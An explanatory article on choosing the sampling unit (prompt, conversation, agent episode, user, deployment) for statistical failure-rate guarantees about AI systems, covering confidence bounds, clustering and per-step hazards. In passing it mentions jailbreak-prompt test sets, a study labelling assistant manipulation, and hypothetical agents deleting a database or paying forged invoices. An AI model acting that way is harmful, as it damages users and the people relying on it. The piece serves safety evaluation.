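# Choosing the sampling unit for AI guarantees: prompts, conversations or agent episodes

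## What does it mean to choose a sampling unit?

A statistical guarantee about an AI system has the form "with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 X fail". To produce one, developers and outside testers run the system many times, count the failures, and calculate how high the true failure rate could be given that count. X is the sampling unit, the kind of thing the tester draws at random and judges as failed or not, and the guarantee has no definite meaning until someone specifies it.

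Suppose a chat service handles a million conversations a day, each with ten responses from the model, and a tester states that fewer than 1 in 1,000 X go wrong. If X means responses, the statement allows almost 10,000 bad responses a day. Those could be spread across almost 10,000 conversations, about 1 in 100, or confined to about 1,000 conversations in which every response is bad, about 1 in 1,000. If X means conversations, fewer than 1,000 conversations a day go wrong. The number of bad conversations can therefore differ tenfold between the two readings, and a reader cannot tell from the wording which one the tester meant.

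### The parts of a guarantee

A tester has to fix five things before the guarantee can be true or false: the reference distribution (the population the units come from, with its probabilities), the sampling unit, the failure event (the rule for deciding whether a unit failed), the bound (here 1 in 1,000) and the confidence (here 95%).

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, set out a guarantee that fits almost any sampling unit. The tester draws a task from a fixed distribution P, runs the system on it and records the output A. A function fail(A) returns 1 if the output contains a failure and 0 if not, and the guarantee bounds the probability of failure by ε with confidence 1 − α. They define failure more narrowly than usual, counting only kinds that testing has not yet turned up, because a developer can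 fix or plan for known kinds such as a leaked password or a deleted database. A may be a single response or the full record of work by an agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a command line), as long as it holds enough information for somebody to judge it. The same mathematics therefore covers a one-line answer and a day of coding, and what the result means depends on how the tester defines A and P.

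Defining failure requires as much care as choosing the sampling unit. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model on 90 prompts and scored them under three increasingly broad definitions of failure. The first counted only harmful answers, the second added any answer that should have been a refusal, and the third added gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Google's Gemma almost never did. Gemma failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, well above GPT-OSS's rate. A comparison of the two models' failure rates therefore depends mostly on the definition used.

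### The candidate units

The context is everything the model has as input when it produces a response, including its own earlier outputs. A turn is one user message and the model's response to it. Five sampling units come up often, listed below from smallest to largest.

| Sampling unit | What one draw contains | An everyday failure |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a fixed context | One answer | A shop's chatbot gives the wrong deadline for returning shoes |
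| Conversation | All the turns that share one context | A chatbot declines to suggest a dose of a prescription drug, then suggests one two messages later |
| Agent episode | One complete run on a task, from instruction to stop, with every action | A coding agent builds the requested feature and deletes a customer database on the way |
| Account over a period | Everything one user's account does in, say, a month | A pharmacy assistant renews the same prescription in three separate conversations, each renewal proper by itself |
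| Whole deployment | Everything the released system does until its developer withdraws it | A mail assistant sends one patient's letter to another patient, once in two years |

The conversation example follows *TAF-MED* (2026), a test in which a user announces a plan to treat an illness without a doctor and sends three messages. A conversation is unsafe if any response in it is unsafe. *TAF-MED* also reports a "collapse" rate, which is the share of conversations with a safe first response that had an unsafe second or third response. This is still a rate per conversation, but over a different population, because it excludes conversations whose first response was unsafe. A model whose first response is often unsafe could therefore have a low collapse rate, which is presumably why *TAF-MED* reports every estimate with its own numerator and denominator.

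An account is an incomplete sampling unit until the tester states the period, because a thousand accounts watched for a year have much more exposure than a thousand watched for a month. Drug safety has the same problem. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for people who investigate side effects, recommends a binomial probability calculation when the denominator is patients and a Poisson calculation when it is patient-years.

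The whole deployment is the natural unit when even one failure is unacceptable. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, gives as one motive behavior so catastrophic that it must not happen even once in deployment. But a developer releases a given system only once, so nobody can draw a sample of 3,000 releases, and testers extrapolate from a smaller unit instead. In the stress-testing study above, the researchers multiply the failure rate per response by the expected number of queries, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 over a million queries gives 1,000 expected failures. That count is useful for sizing an incident team, but it has no confidence level of its own.

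### Two sources of chance

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities that it computes from the context. The same prompt can therefore give a good answer on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday. A test result depends on which input the tester drew and also on which answer the model happened to sample. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first of these data noise and the second prediction noise, and separates them with a standard identity:

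total variance = variance between questions of the average score + average variance of the score within a question.

Two imaginary models show why the split matters. Model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while Model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others. Both fail on 1% of responses to randomly drawn prompts, with the same total variance, but the variance is all prediction noise for A and all data noise for B. Suppose a tester draws one prompt at random and samples 3,000 answers to it. Model A fails about 30 times. Model B fails either 0 or 3,000 times, and 99 in 100 such testers will see no failures from it.

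Some research designs deliberately fix one source of randomness. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix the prompt and study only the model's own sampling. They show how much the results depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. With one model and one prompt, they saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. ARC instead sets the temperature to 0, which makes the model deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the input.

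A similar choice arises with ordinary benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider error bars because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. Collecting more answers per question reduces only prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger source of error when comparing two models on the same questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the answers. Those results concern differences in accuracy, however. For rare failures that a few odd inputs trigger, the choice of inputs could easily be the larger source of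 error, as with Model B.

### From a count of failures to a bound

The standard tool for turning a count into a bound is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose x out of n independent units fail. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate p that solves

P(at most x failures in n units, if the true rate is p) = 0.05.

At any higher rate, a count of x or lower would have a probability below 1 in 20. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) defines the 95% as the percentage of repeated samples in which the prediction about the true proportion is correct. The 95% is not the probability that this particular model is safe.

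If none of n sampled units fails, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p at about 3/n. The chance of n clean units is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For n = 3,000, the bound is about 1 in 1,000 (the exact value is 0.000998). If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a tester would see 3,000 clean units in a row only 4.97% of the time.

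The sentence at the head of this section requires 3,000 draws without a failure, whatever X is, but the work involved varies enormously with X. Three thousand responses may take an afternoon. Three thousand ten-turn conversations need 30,000 responses, and someone or something to play the user. Three thousand two-hour agent episodes take 6,000 hours of running time. One failure in 3,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 630, and a tester who wants to allow one failure and still get a bound below 1 in 1,000 needs roughly 4,740 units.

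Conventions differ slightly between papers. Nazeri and colleagues put half of the permitted error on each side of the interval even when there are no failures. This raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 3.7/n, so 3,000 clean units give a bound of 1 in 810. Regulators require the rule of three for drug trials in which a given side effect never appeared, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* repeats the accompanying warning that the absence of an event in the trial does not mean the drug is free of it.

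The formula also assumes that the tester chose n in advance. A tester who checks the bound after every run and stops when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues give a bound that stays valid no matter when the tester stops.

### Independence and exchangeability

Clopper–Pearson requires independent units with a common failure rate, so testers have to ensure that one unit's failure doesn't change the odds of another's. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in simulation, resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode so that nothing carries over. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) treats a whole input window of about 43,700 events as the unit. The model passes a window only if it reads every event correctly, and each window gets its own random seed and a separate run. If all 299 windows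 pass, the pass rate is above 99% with 95% confidence (the lower bound is 0.990031). Counting events as units would have given about 13 million error-free draws and a much higher bound, but errors inside a window may depend on each other, so the paper reports event counts only as description.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent sampling from one population. Units are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 agent episodes in one copy of a test environment. Nine copies in ten are harmless, and in the tenth a broken tool makes half of all episodes fail. The episodes are exchangeable because their order carries no information, but they aren't independent, because they all share the same copy. Nine testers in ten would see no failures and report a rate below 1 in 1,000, while the true rate over all environments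 is 5%. Running each episode in a fresh environment would have avoided this. The turns of a conversation usually aren't even exchangeable, because each response depends on the ones before it, so their order matters.

### A certificate per prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) treats the two sources of chance separately. It presents a program, also called BEAVER, that computes lower and upper limits on the probability that a model's response to one prompt is acceptable, without sampling answers. The program starts from the empty response, computes the model's probabilities for every next token, and keeps extending whichever unfinished text is most probable. When a response is complete, a fixed automatic check (the "oracle") accepts or rejects it. The lower limit is the total probability of the accepted responses, and the upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of the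 rejected ones. In the paper's toy example, a request to list files, eight runs of the model place the chance of an acceptable command between 0.58 and 0.91.

A prompt is "risky" if the upper limit is below 0.9, meaning that the model gives a forbidden response more than 10% of the time. It is "safe" if the lower limit is at least 0.9, and otherwise "open". For each of three tasks (leaking email addresses, writing insecure code, producing toxic text), Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random, counted the risky ones and computed a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for the proportion of risky prompts. On toxicity, 281 prompts were risky for Google's Gemma-3-12B (interval 90.3% to 96.1%) and 54 for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B (13.8% to 22.8%). On the email task, at least 42% of prompts were risky for each of the five models.

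The sampling unit here is a prompt, and a failure is a prompt whose whole distribution of responses is judged risky. A prompt that draws a toxic response 9% of the time counts as safe. The percentages are therefore shares of risky prompts, not failure rates per response. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, 18% of the sampled prompts were risky, while the average chance of a toxic response was between 9% and 32%.

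The researchers built the reference distribution themselves. They combined each of 50 base requests (32 for code) with between 100 and 200 generated jailbreak instructions, then sampled uniformly from the resulting populations of 10,000, 4,096 and 5,000 prompts. This distribution is suited to studying what an attacker can extract from a model whose weights are public, but it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary customer gets a toxic reply.

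Open prompts count as not risky, so the interval's lower end is a valid lower bound on the true risky share, but its upper end is not a valid upper bound. On the code task, Qwen3-4B had 103 risky prompts, 54 safe and 143 open, so the true number of risky prompts in that sample could be anything from 103 to 246. Wadhwa and colleagues can say that at least a certain number of prompts are risky, but before release a developer wants to say that at most a certain number are. A tester who needed an upper bound could count every prompt without a safe verdict as risky, but for Qwen3-4B on toxicity that is already 158 of 300.

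The certificate covers one system prompt, one user message and a response of at most 16 tokens for email addresses or 32 for the other tasks, sampled at temperature 1. It depends on the oracle being right. It does not cover later turns, and certificates for whole conversations need other methods. In one experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues did make the model's own writing part of the context. They used two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task, and applied BEAVER to the answer that followed each chain. With DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others.

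## How do the same data look when counted by message, conversation or user?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often people show signs of distress to ChatGPT, both by person and by message. It estimates that 0.07% of the people active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of people and 0.03% of messages. The rate per person is seven times the rate per message in the first case and five times in the second, although both rates describe the same traffic. A newspaper could accurately report the psychosis or mania estimates as 1 message in 10,000 or, as the Australian Psychological Society calculated, 560,000 people a week.

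These figures count what users show, not how often the model fails. Calculating a failure rate would also require the share of those exchanges in which the model responded badly, which OpenAI does not give for ordinary traffic. It does give relative changes, such as an estimated 65% fewer undesired responses in difficult mental-health conversations after an update to GPT-5. It also gives scores on test sets of more than 1,000 conversations each, where the updated model behaved as intended in 91% to 97% of cases. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Clinicians separately graded about 1,800 single responses. The one blog post therefore contains rates per user, message, conversation and response.

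### From messages to people

To convert a per-message rate to a per-user rate, a reader needs to know how many messages each user sends. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, an average of about 26 per user.

Suppose every message had the same 0.01% chance of showing signs of psychosis or mania, whoever sent it. The chance that a user sends at least one such message in a week would then be

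1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁶ = 0.26%.

OpenAI's reported user rate is 0.07%, between three and four times lower than it would be if messages were flagged independently. For 100,000 users who send 2.6 million messages a week, OpenAI's message rate implies 260 flagged messages. Independent flags would fall on almost 260 different people, but the user rate implies only 70, who send an average of 3.7 flagged messages each. The same calculation for emotional attachment gives 780 flagged messages from 150 people, or about five each.

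The flags cluster because some people are much more likely than others to trigger one with any given message. Heavy use alone can't explain the clustering. When the chance per message is this small, a person who sends ten times as many messages is about ten times as likely to send a flagged one, so the expected number of flagged people hardly depends on how the messages are spread over users.

The estimate is rough. OpenAI gives 0.01% to one significant digit, and rounding alone allows 1.7 to 6 flagged messages per flagged person. The estimate from the attachment figures is firmer, at 4 to 6. The message volume dates from July and the prevalence from October, and OpenAI's post does not state how many flagged messages make a flagged user. Even if the rule required two, independent flags would identify only about 0.0003% of users, so reaching 0.07% would still require clustering. Some of the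 clustering may come from false alarms, which OpenAI accepts in order to catch more real cases. A novelist who spends an evening writing a delusional character might trigger the detector a dozen times.

A guaranteed limit on the rate of bad responses per message also limits the share of users who get one, but the reverse isn't true. If fewer than 1 in 10,000 messages get a bad response, then fewer than 26 in 10,000 users get one in an average week. This holds however the failures cluster, because the number of people affected can't exceed the number of bad responses. If failures cluster as the flags do, the true number of people affected is four or five times lower than this limit, and each of them gets several bad responses. A person who gets five bad responses during a manic episode may be in more danger than five people who get one each, even though the rate per message is the same.

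OpenAI's third pair of figures, on suicide, can't be converted even this roughly, because the two figures use different definitions. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The message figure therefore also includes vaguer signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan. Dividing as before would give almost nine flagged messages per flagged person, but an unknown part of that comes from the wider definition.

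Secondhand reports can also change the unit. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported the 0.05% as a share of conversations rather than messages. With ten messages to a conversation, as in the chat service imagined earlier, the two shares could differ tenfold. A different paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), studies users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It points out that nearly everything the public knows about ChatGPT use comes from the company's own aggregate reports. Readers of those reports can't recount the logs by another unit.

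### Long conversations and short ones

Differences in conversation length complicate the step from counting turns to counting conversations. In a made-up set of 1,000 conversations, 900 have 2 turns and 100 have 50. Ten of the long conversations contain one bad response each, and there are no other bad responses. The conversations come from 500 people who held two each, and the ten bad responses went to ten different people.

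| What the tester counts | Failures | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 10 | 6,800 | 0.15% |
| Conversations | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Users | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Conversations of 50 turns | 10 | 100 | 10% |

All four rates are correct. Only a tenth of the conversations are long, but they contain 5,000 of the 6,800 turns. A tester who samples turns at random from the logs will therefore see mostly long conversations, while one who samples conversations will see mostly short ones. The mean conversation length is 6.8 turns when averaged over conversations and 37 when averaged over turns. The 1% rate doesn't describe anyone's experience well, since people who stopped after two turns had no failures and people who went on for fifty had a 10% chance of one.

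When conversations differ in length, the rate per turn can be higher than the rate per conversation. If the same ten conversations had gone wrong at every turn, 500 of the 6,800 turns would be bad, or 7.4%, but the rate per conversation would still be 1%.

The first and second rows of the table differ in both the failure event and the weighting. The failure event changes from "this response is bad" to "at least one response in this conversation is bad". A 50-turn conversation has 25 times the weight of a 2-turn conversation in the first row and the same weight in the second. If we change only the weighting, the share of bad responses falls from 0.15% when every turn counts equally to 0.02% when every conversation does. This is because 2% of the responses are bad in each of the ten failed conversations and none are bad in the other 990, which averages to 0.02% over the 1,000 conversations.

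Medical statisticians have worked through the same problem for cluster-randomised trials, in which researchers assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) use a fictional trial with three clusters of 10 participants, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 over participants and 3 over clusters. They treat these as two different estimands (precise descriptions of what a trial sets out to estimate), called the participant-average and cluster-average effects. The two effects differ when cluster size is "informative", meaning that outcomes or treatment effects differ between large and small clusters.

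Unlike a treatment effect, a failure rate involves no comparison between groups, so its per-message and per-conversation averages differ whenever failures depend on conversation length. For example, if bad responses tend to come late in a conversation, longer conversations will tend to have higher failure rates.

Kahan and colleagues choose between the averages based on the trial's purpose. If a hospital programme aims to cut deaths, the average over patients gives its effect on the population. If the aim is to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average over doctors may matter as well. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to know how many bad responses the public receives should weight turns equally. Someone who wants to know what to expect from a new chat needs the average over conversations, preferably with the conversation length stated.

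Their warning about software also applies to chat logs. Two standard methods for grouped data, mixed-effects models with a random intercept and generalized estimating equations with an exchangeable correlation structure, weight the data according to cluster size and how strongly members of a cluster resemble each other. When cluster size is informative, meaning it is related to the outcome, the result is neither the participant average nor the cluster average, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. An evaluator who fits such a model to turns nested in conversations gets a number between the per-turn and per-conversation averages. The evaluator can avoid this by taking a simple weighted average, with the weights the question calls for, and using the grouping only to compute the error bars.

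It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, re-analysed a trial of blood transfusion in six hospitals with 91 to 201 patients each. The per-patient and per-hospital averages differed by more than 10% for 5 of 17 outcomes. The largest gap was in a quality-of-life score, with a benefit of 4.15 points per patient and 2.84 per hospital. The confidence intervals were much wider than that gap, so chance may account for some of it. But the gap generally grows with the variation in size, and size varied far more in the chat logs that Schessl (2026) analysed in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, where conversations ran from 11 to 507 turns.

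Usage statistics have the same ambiguity. Chatterji and colleagues classify messages by topic but report that three topics account for nearly 80% of conversations. If conversations about practical guidance run longer than quick look-ups, the shares by message and by conversation will differ.

### What 5,000 clean turns are worth

The sampling unit also determines how much evidence a test contains. Suppose a tester runs 200 conversations of 25 turns each and finds no bad response. If the turns are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/5,000, or 0.06%, on the rate of bad turns. Counting by conversation gives a bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, on the rate of conversations with a bad response.

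The 0.06% depends on an assumption that conversations rarely satisfy. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of grouping with the design effect, the factor by which grouping shrinks the effective sample size. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, trace it to the statistician Leslie Kish. For groups of m observations it is

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

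The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike two observations from the same group are. At 0 they are no more alike than observations from different groups, and at 1 they are identical. When failures are rare and one turn in a conversation has failed, ρ is roughly the chance that another turn, picked at random from the same conversation, has failed too.

The formula comes from adding up variances. If a single turn's score has variance σ², the total over m turns has variance mσ² plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of turns. Dividing by mσ², the variance if the turns were independent, gives the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1). The tester then divides the 5,000 turns by the design effect and applies the rule of three to the result.

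| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of turns | Upper bound per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.01 | 1.24 | 4,032 | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 1,471 | 0.20% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 385 | 0.78% |
| 1 | 25 | 200 | 1.5% |

At ρ = 1 each conversation is worth a single turn, and the bound per turn is the same as the bound per conversation.

This is a cautious way to use ρ, because ρ alone doesn't determine how likely a conversation is to be clean. Suppose ρ is 0.1 because failures occur only in a few bad conversations, where each turn has a one in ten chance of failing. Then 93% of bad conversations would show at least one failure within 25 turns, and 200 clean conversations would give a bound of 0.16% instead of 0.20%. No other pattern with the same ρ gives a bound noticeably above 0.20%, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the chance that a conversation contains a failure is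 at least about mp divided by the design effect when the failure rate p is small.

The formula also shows that a testing budget is better spent on more conversations than on longer ones. With ρ at 0.1, doubling the length of all 200 conversations doubles the number of turns to 10,000 but raises the effective number only from 1,471 to 1,695. Doubling the number of conversations, at the same cost, raises it to 2,941. At that ρ, 200 conversations of any length are worth at most 2,000 independent turns. Longer conversations may still be worth testing if real users have them, because they represent a different population.

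All of this assumes that the tester knows ρ, which can't be estimated when nothing failed. Every turn has the same score, so there is no variation between or within conversations, and the estimate comes out as zero divided by zero. The US National Center for Health Statistics has the same problem when a survey finds no cases, because the effective sample size is then undefined. Its rule, given in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017), is to use the plain sample size and send the estimate to an official for review.

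That rule is wrong for a safety guarantee because it returns 0.06%, the most favourable number in the table, though it makes sense for an agency deciding whether a percentage is reliable enough to print. The cautious default is to set ρ to 1 and count conversations. A tester who wants to claim better than 1.5% per turn needs an estimate of ρ from other data. Medical researchers routinely use such estimates, and *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* lists ρ for 39 patient characteristics to help them plan trials. A chatbot tester might estimate ρ from milder, more frequent failures or from an earlier version of the model. Grave failures may not cluster in the same way, so the guarantee should state the borrowed value as an assumption.

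### Error bars on grouped data

When failures are common, the data reveal their own clustering. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic, brought the standard correction to language-model benchmarks. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, or ask the same question in several languages, and Miller's advice was to compute "clustered standard errors" for them. With sᵢ as the score on question i and s̄ as the average over all n questions, the formula is

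SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to get all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the questions behave independently, the products cancel and the naive error stands.

Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about threefold. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9, so the questions carried as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. The standard error rose by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, which puts 250 mathematics problems into several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These differences are hard to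 guess in advance, so it is worth computing the correction each time.

Miller also warned against pooling repeated answers. If a model answers each of N questions K times, the K × N answers are not independent observations, so the tester should average the scores for each question before computing the error. He also recommended comparing two models on their question-by-question differences and checking beforehand that a benchmark is large enough to detect the difference of interest.

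If nothing fails, every sᵢ equals s̄, so every product in the formula is zero and the clustered standard error is zero too. Clustered standard errors therefore suit accuracy scores, where a model gets a fair number of questions wrong. A tester who has seen no failures and wants to give a guarantee still has to count independent units.

The advice has since become conventional, at least in published guidance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) asks researchers to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation, and warns that ordinary clustered standard errors can be too small with fewer than about 20 clusters. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for these calculations, arguing that the statistics were decades old and lacked only a standard implementation.

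Schessl studied conversations, in which each turn depends on the one before it. Five German-speaking people contributed 202 of their conversations with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude, 11,639 turns in all. Schessl computed 66 measurements for each turn and had a Claude model label the turns for manipulative behavior by the assistant and two related patterns. Schessl then looked for associations between the measurements and the labels.

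The usual analysis, which treats the 11,639 turns as independent, found 81 significant associations. Schessl then applied two corrections. The first replaces n turns by n(1 − r₁)/(1 + r₁), where r₁ is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a measurement at one turn and the same measurement at the next. For running totals, r₁ was 0.928, so the 11,639 turns counted as 435 independent ones. For a measure of how far each message moved in meaning from the previous one, r₁ was 0.057 and the turns counted as 10,394. The second correction is a bootstrap that draws whole conversations at random, with replacement, 2,000 times and recomputes the association each time. Of the 81 associations, 47 remained significant after both corrections and 34 (42%) did not.

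Schessl held out 50 conversations to check the results. Of the associations that survived correction in the other 152 conversations, 25 of 44 replicated in the held-out set, compared with 9 of 30 that had passed only the uncorrected test. Uncorrected analysis seems to be the norm, since 26 of the roughly 30 papers with turn-level statistics that Schessl surveyed did not correct for dependence between turns.

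The 42% is weaker evidence than the paper's subtitle suggests. An association that fails a stricter test can still be real, and 9 of the 30 rejected ones replicated. The first correction is also too severe. When two series are correlated with each other, the reduction in effective turns depends on the product of their autocorrelations, but Schessl used only the measurement's, as if the labels never changed from turn to turn. With a label autocorrelation of 0.5, for example, the running totals would keep about 4,300 effective turns instead of 435. Schessl also wrongly states that purely random labels would make the uncorrected test raise false alarms about 70% of the time. If the labels were assigned by independent coin flips, the order of the turns wouldn't matter and the test would raise false alarms about 5% of the time, as designed.

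The correction is too lenient in another respect, because the bootstrap treats the 202 conversations as independent when only five people held them. Two chats by the same person are likely to share topics, habits and ways of provoking the model. If one person's style produced an association, resampling conversations would mostly reproduce it. Counted by user, the study has only five observations, far below Lin's rough minimum of 20 clusters. Schessl acknowledges the small number of users and doesn't present the 42% as a general constant.

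## How do small per-step failure rates add up over a long interaction?

The formula that converted ChatGPT's flag rate per message into an expected rate per user also converts a failure rate per step into a failure rate per agent episode. A step is one action by the model, such as a tool call or a message. The formula also applies to the turns of a conversation.

### Independent steps

Suppose an episode has T steps and each one fails with probability ε, whatever happens at the others. One step goes well with probability 1 − ε. Independent probabilities multiply, so all T steps go well with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ, and

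P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

If each step independently has a 1% chance of failing, 63% of 100-step episodes will contain a failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of failed agent runs, that at 99% reliability per step the chance of a clean run drops below one half at 69 steps. For a small per-step failure rate ε, this happens at about 0.69/ε steps, so cutting the rate tenfold lets an episode run about ten times as long with the same chance of no failures.

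For short episodes, the chance of at least one failure is close to Tε, the number of steps times the failure rate per step. Ten independent steps at 1% give 9.6%, against 10% from simple addition. The gap widens with length because more episodes fail more than once, and simple addition counts those episodes more than once.

Developers usually need the formula the other way round, because they start from the failure rate δ that they can accept per episode. The per-step rate that just meets it is

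ε = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T), or roughly δ/T.

If steps fail independently, a small episode failure rate is roughly the per-step rate times the number of steps. Holding a 200-step episode to 1 failure in 1,000 therefore takes a per-step rate of about 5 in a million. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper on chains of reasoning steps, uses the same approximation to give a safe length of δ/ε, the target failure rate divided by the per-step rate. Under the same target, an agent that fails at 1 step in 10,000 could run for only 10 steps.

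Counting steps instead of episodes doesn't by itself reduce the testing needed. By the rule of three, showing a per-step failure rate below 5 in a million takes about 600,000 steps without a failure. That is 3,000 episodes of 200 steps, the same number the rule requires to show a per-episode failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Counting steps saves effort only if the tester can sample them without running the earlier parts of the episodes, for instance by using recorded logs. However, the tested model might never have produced the contexts in those logs.

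### When steps depend on each other

Let pₜ be the share of all episodes that fail at step t, whether or not they also fail elsewhere. Without any assumption about how the steps are related,

largest pₜ ≤ P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T.

The share of episodes with a failure is at least the failure rate at the worst step, because every episode that fails at that step counts toward the share. It is at most the sum of the failure rates at all steps, capped at 100%, because the sum counts each failed episode at least once. With a 1% failure rate at each of 100 steps, this share can therefore be anything from 1% to 100%.

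A 1% failure rate at each step can mean that as few as 1% of episodes contain a failure, or that all of them do. Suppose 1 episode in 100 starts with an expired password, which makes every step fail, and the other episodes have no failures. Each step then fails in 1% of episodes, and 1% of episodes contain a failure. Now suppose an agent pays 100 invoices per episode, including one forgery that is equally likely to be in any position, and it always pays the forgery. Each step again fails in 1% of episodes, but every episode contains a failure.

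In both cases, and when steps are independent, an episode has one failure on average. But a failed episode contains 100 failures with the expired password, 1 with the forged invoice, and an average of about 1.6 with independent steps. Dividing the average number of failures per episode by these numbers gives the share of episodes that fail, which is 1%, 100% and 63% respectively. The episode failure rate is therefore lower than under independence when failures tend to occur together, and higher when one failure rules out others.

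For rare failures, a developer who wants an upper limit on the episode failure rate gains almost nothing by assuming that steps fail independently. At 5 failures per million steps over 200 steps, adding the per-step rates gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 however the failures are related, while the formula for independent steps gives 0.9995 in 1,000. The sum is the better choice because it doesn't require assuming independence. It may be far too pessimistic, though. If the same few episodes fail at every step, the true episode rate is 5 in a million, 200 times lower than the limit.

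### The general formula

An exact answer needs a different kind of per-step rate. The hazard rate at step t, written λₜ, is the chance that the first failure happens at that step, given none so far. To finish clean, an episode has to get through step 1, then through step 2 having got through step 1, and so on, which gives

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T).

This holds for any pattern of dependence between steps. It becomes the independent-step formula when every hazard equals ε, a weaker condition than independence because the hazard concerns only the first failure. For example, the independent-step formula still applies to an agent whose first mistake triggers fifty more, provided the chance of a first mistake, given none so far, is the same at every step.

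| Pattern of failures, each step failing in 1% of episodes | Hazard at step 1 | Hazard at step 51 | Hazard at step 100 | Episodes with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired password: 1 episode in 100 fails at every step | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Independent steps | 1% | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Forged invoice: exactly one failure per episode | 1% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, an agent that has paid 50 genuine invoices has 50 left, one of them forged, so its hazard has doubled. After 99 genuine invoices, the next one is certain to be forged.

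"1% per step" is therefore ambiguous. *The Deterministic Horizon* proves that if each step has at most an ε chance of error given that all earlier steps were right, the chance of at least one error in T steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. A 1% limit on this conditional chance, called the hazard, therefore caps the chance of an error in a 100-step episode at about 63%. If the 1% instead limits the share of all episodes that fail at each step, the cap is 100%, as in the forged invoice example.

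### Easy and hard episodes

The hazard, meaning the chance of failure at a step given no earlier failure, can fall over an episode even if the model doesn't change. Suppose 90% of episodes are easy, with a 0.1% chance of failure at each step, and 10% are hard, with a 9.1% chance. The average hazard at the first step is 1%. Hard episodes tend to fail early, so the episodes that reach later steps without failing are mostly easy. The hazard drops to 0.25% by step 21 and 0.11% by step 51, but never below the 0.1% rate for easy episodes.

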